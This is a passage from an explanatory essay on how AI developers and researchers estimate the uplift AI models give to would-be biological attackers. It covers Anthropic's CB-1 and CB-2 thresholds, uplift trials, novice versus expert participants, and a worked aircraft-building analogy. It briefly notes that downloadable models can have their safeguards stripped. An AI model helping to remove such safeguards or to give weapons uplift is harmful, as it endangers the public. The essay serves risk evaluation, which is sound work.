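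Suppose an aircraft builder wants to make just one flight and can't let anyone know about the project. The estimate for the last stage might rise from 0.6 to 0.9 because one flight is enough, but the estimate for the building stage might fall from 0.3 to 0.2 because the builder can't ask anyone for help.

0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.063

The two changes cancel exactly with these numbers, but slightly different guesses would make the secretive builder more likely to succeed than the hobbyist, or much less likely. Aircraft records can't settle this because they include hardly anyone who built in secret and wanted to fly only once.

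Uplift also depends on what help the person already has. An AI adds less for someone who can ask a forum of experienced builders than for someone who can't ask anyone. But a commercial AI may refuse to help a person with something to hide, and the company will have a record of the conversation.

Malicious projects, especially those that failed quietly, have left no record comparable to the hundreds of aircraft crashes that accident investigators can study. Steph Batalis, a biosecurity researcher at Georgetown University, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. She adds that this makes it hard to tell whether attacks are rare because people lack the knowledge or because very few want to carry one out.

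### How developers turn evidence into thresholds

AI developers have to decide whether to release each new AI model before these numbers are available. Most add safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety document published with those models, defines the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

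An AI model crosses the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a known type of weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher threshold, CB-2, which concerns new types of weapon, if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's few leading specialists.

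Neither threshold is a number. "Significantly help" could mean a risk ratio of 1.5 or 5, and it doesn't specify how many attempts to expect. According to Anterola and colleagues, laws in California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. This definition sets the amount of harm but not how likely that harm has to be.

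Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, shows how a developer applies such thresholds. The company treats Opus 5.5 as having crossed CB-1 but not CB-2. It found the model only modestly different from Mythos 5.1, with no improvement in several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. The earlier system card listed these weaknesses as few new ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor technical calibration and mistakes that take considerable expertise to catch. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

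Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident that a model passes CB-1, and that it has applied the label conservatively. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies likewise added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. For the lower threshold, uncertainty is therefore enough to trigger the safeguards, even if nobody has shown that a novice could succeed.

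CB-2 seems to work differently, since Anthropic has so far concluded each time that the model falls short of the threshold. The margin appears narrow. In June 2026, Anthropic called its decision on Mythos 5 a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and said that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A model can therefore provide a good deal of uplift and still fall below the threshold. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes since its previous report, so decisions made before and after the update may not be directly comparable.

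In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the evidence. Participants had 16 hours to complete a planning exercise with the model's help. In one scenario, 13 of 16 said they could not have finished in time without it, as did 14 of 16 in another. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still made subtle errors of judgement throughout.

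These results suggest that the model saves a lot of time on plans that probably wouldn't work. They are weaker evidence of uplift than they look, because the participants guessed how they would have done without the model, and such guesses shifted during the Cambridge trial.

Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews most of these documents, agrees with the decision but asks what score would have changed it. That complaint is hard to answer because, if a developer hasn't said beforehand what result would cross the threshold, outsiders can't tell whether it applied the threshold or moved it to fit the result. He also doubts that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

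*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that the decision rested mostly on exercises in which experts and non-experts tried the model and judged its advice, and less on automated tests. This is sensible because a person can notice bad judgement that a scoring program would miss, but it makes the result depend on a few opinions. When experts rated Mythos 5.1's helpfulness from 0 to 4, two chemistry specialists compared it to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

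*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes adding warning levels below each threshold and fixing in advance what result would trigger them. Partial evidence would then lead to some extra caution instead of another finding that the model hasn't quite crossed the threshold. Developers would still have to judge whether a warning level had been reached, but they would have less room to choose the standard after seeing the results.

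Risk depends on a model's safeguards as well as its ability. Anterola and colleagues account for this by multiplying the expected harm from AI by a factor that depends on who can use it. The factor is 1 for ordinary public access, lower if the developer vets users, and possibly higher if anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards. Anthropic's latest models fit this scheme fairly well. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, but the public version has strong biology safeguards and organisations must apply to use the other. Estimates of how much such measures reduce the factor are mostly guesswork.

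Anterola and colleagues wanted to replace these judgements with a common numerical limit for all companies, but they concluded that the evidence was too limited to support one for biological risks. They still found the calculation useful for identifying missing measurements. That is probably its best use for now, because multiplying four guesses can give a result that looks much more precise than any of them.

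### Novices or trained people

Researchers disagree about who should take part in uplift tests. Those who favour testing novices point out that novices far outnumber specialists. Even if each novice has a tiny chance of success, a small increase in that chance across so many people could matter more than a large increase for a few specialists.

Most of the biosecurity experts interviewed by Transformer were more worried about trained people than about novices. A trained person knows what to ask and has a better chance of carrying out the answer. In Anthropic's own exercises, users who knew how to challenge the AI caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. Trained people would probably also benefit sooner as AI improves, so a developer that waits until novices succeed may notice the danger late.

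The aircraft calculation shows why both sides can find support in the same data. In the next table, which again uses invented numbers, the chances of getting parts and passing the tests stay at 0.7 and 0.6, and an AI raises everyone's chance of a workable plan to 0.95.

| Builder | Workable plan without AI | Building stage | Success without AI | Success with AI | Gain in points | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
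| Beginner | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8% | 4.0% | 3.2 | 4.75 |
| Half-trained | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10.5% | 20.0% | 9.5 | 1.9 |
| Expert | 0.9 | 0.8 | 30.2% | 31.9% | 1.7 | 1.06 |

The beginner has by far the highest risk ratio, but the half-trained builder gains the most percentage points. The expert gains little on either measure because he hardly needed the plan. This pattern fits Ryle's remark about rules and the half-trained, but the numbers here were chosen to illustrate it.

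In this example, the AI adds as many successes among 100 half-trained builders as among 300 beginners. Beginners therefore matter more only if those who try outnumber the half-trained people who try by more than three to one. Nobody knows that ratio for malicious projects, and an uplift trial can't measure it. Transformer notes that the United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biological and biomedical sciences while attacks remain extremely rare, so the number of people with the skill is a poor guide to the number who would use it for harm.

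An AI may also help generalists do specialist work, though the evidence is still weak. Anthropic describes an exercise in which five biologists with doctorates, each paired with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to devise a way to protect crops from an imaginary disease. Two of the teams included a plant disease specialist. Those two teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the others, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

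Anthropic and the organisers concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. But there were only five teams and all of them used AI, so it's hard to know whether AI closed the gap between generalists and experts or whether this task would have shown little gap even without it.

Researchers have favoured novices because they are easy to recruit and similar enough that random assignment produces comparable groups. Trained people vary much more, so one group may do better just because it happens to get two brilliant technicians. One solution is to have each person do two different tasks of similar difficulty, one with AI and one without, in random order. This would work less well for complete beginners, who would learn a lot from the first task.

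The threshold should determine who takes part in the trial. CB-1 refers to people with a basic technical background, so the most relevant participants are science graduates who have never done the task. The Cambridge trial, whose participants were mostly undergraduates, came fairly close. CB-2 concerns well-funded teams, and a trial of undergraduates provides almost no evidence about them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends reporting uplift separately for different groups and levels of expertise. It adds that governments and similarly well-equipped groups may get less relative uplift because they are already capable, but that even a modest improvement could matter more for them.

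### What each kind of evidence can show

The table ranks the main kinds of test by how much of the calculation they cover, from least to most.

| Test | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| An AI answers questions alone | What the AI knows | Whether a user could get the answer and apply it |
| Experts make plans with an AI and judge them | How good the plans can be, and where the AI goes wrong | How well the same people would do without AI |
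| People with and without AI write plans | Uplift at the planning stage | All the physical stages |
| People with and without AI do one physical task | Uplift at one later stage | Whether success carries through to the end |
| People with and without AI do the whole physical sequence | Uplift for the whole project, including retries | The number of attempts and the effects of secrecy |

Over time, studies have produced evidence further down this table. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the early studies and found that they covered only information and planning. One of the first had students use chatbots to plan an attack and concluded that AI would make dangerous biology widely accessible, but it had no comparison group using the internet alone. Studies with such a group found either no statistically significant uplift or a minor uplift of unclear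 significance. Peppin and colleagues knew of no research connecting better information to success at the later stages, and recommended studying the whole chain.

A test lower in the table isn't always better evidence. The Los Alamos trial took place in a real laboratory, but with ten participants it provided little information about success rates. A large written trial can measure its one stage quite precisely. High scores on an automated test may also be weaker evidence than they seem. Anthropic plans to retire one of its biology tests partly because it increasingly doubts that the scores show whether the AI's designs would work.

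Trials of a whole project also need a lot of people, because few participants finish. Suppose researchers wanted an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 6.3% to 12.0% in the aircraft example, using the usual 5% cut-off. The number of people they would need in each group is roughly

7.84 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ and p₁ are the two success rates. This comes to about 400 per group, or 800 people building aeroplanes for several years. To detect the rise from 50% to 95% at the planning stage, fewer than 20 per group would be enough.

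Researchers can learn more from a trial they can afford by recording where each person fails. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests separate measures for finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure. The Cambridge participants' notebooks made part of this breakdown possible. The paper also warns against directly comparing uplift figures from written, computer-based and laboratory studies.

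Adding a third group would make it easier to see how much a plan can help. The first group would get the internet, the second would get the internet and an AI, and the third would get the internet and a plan that experts had already used successfully on the same harmless task. In the aircraft example, their success rates would be 6.3%, 12.0% and 12.6%. Because the last two rates are so close, better AI-written plans could add almost nothing more, and any further uplift would have to come from help with the parts, the building or the testing.
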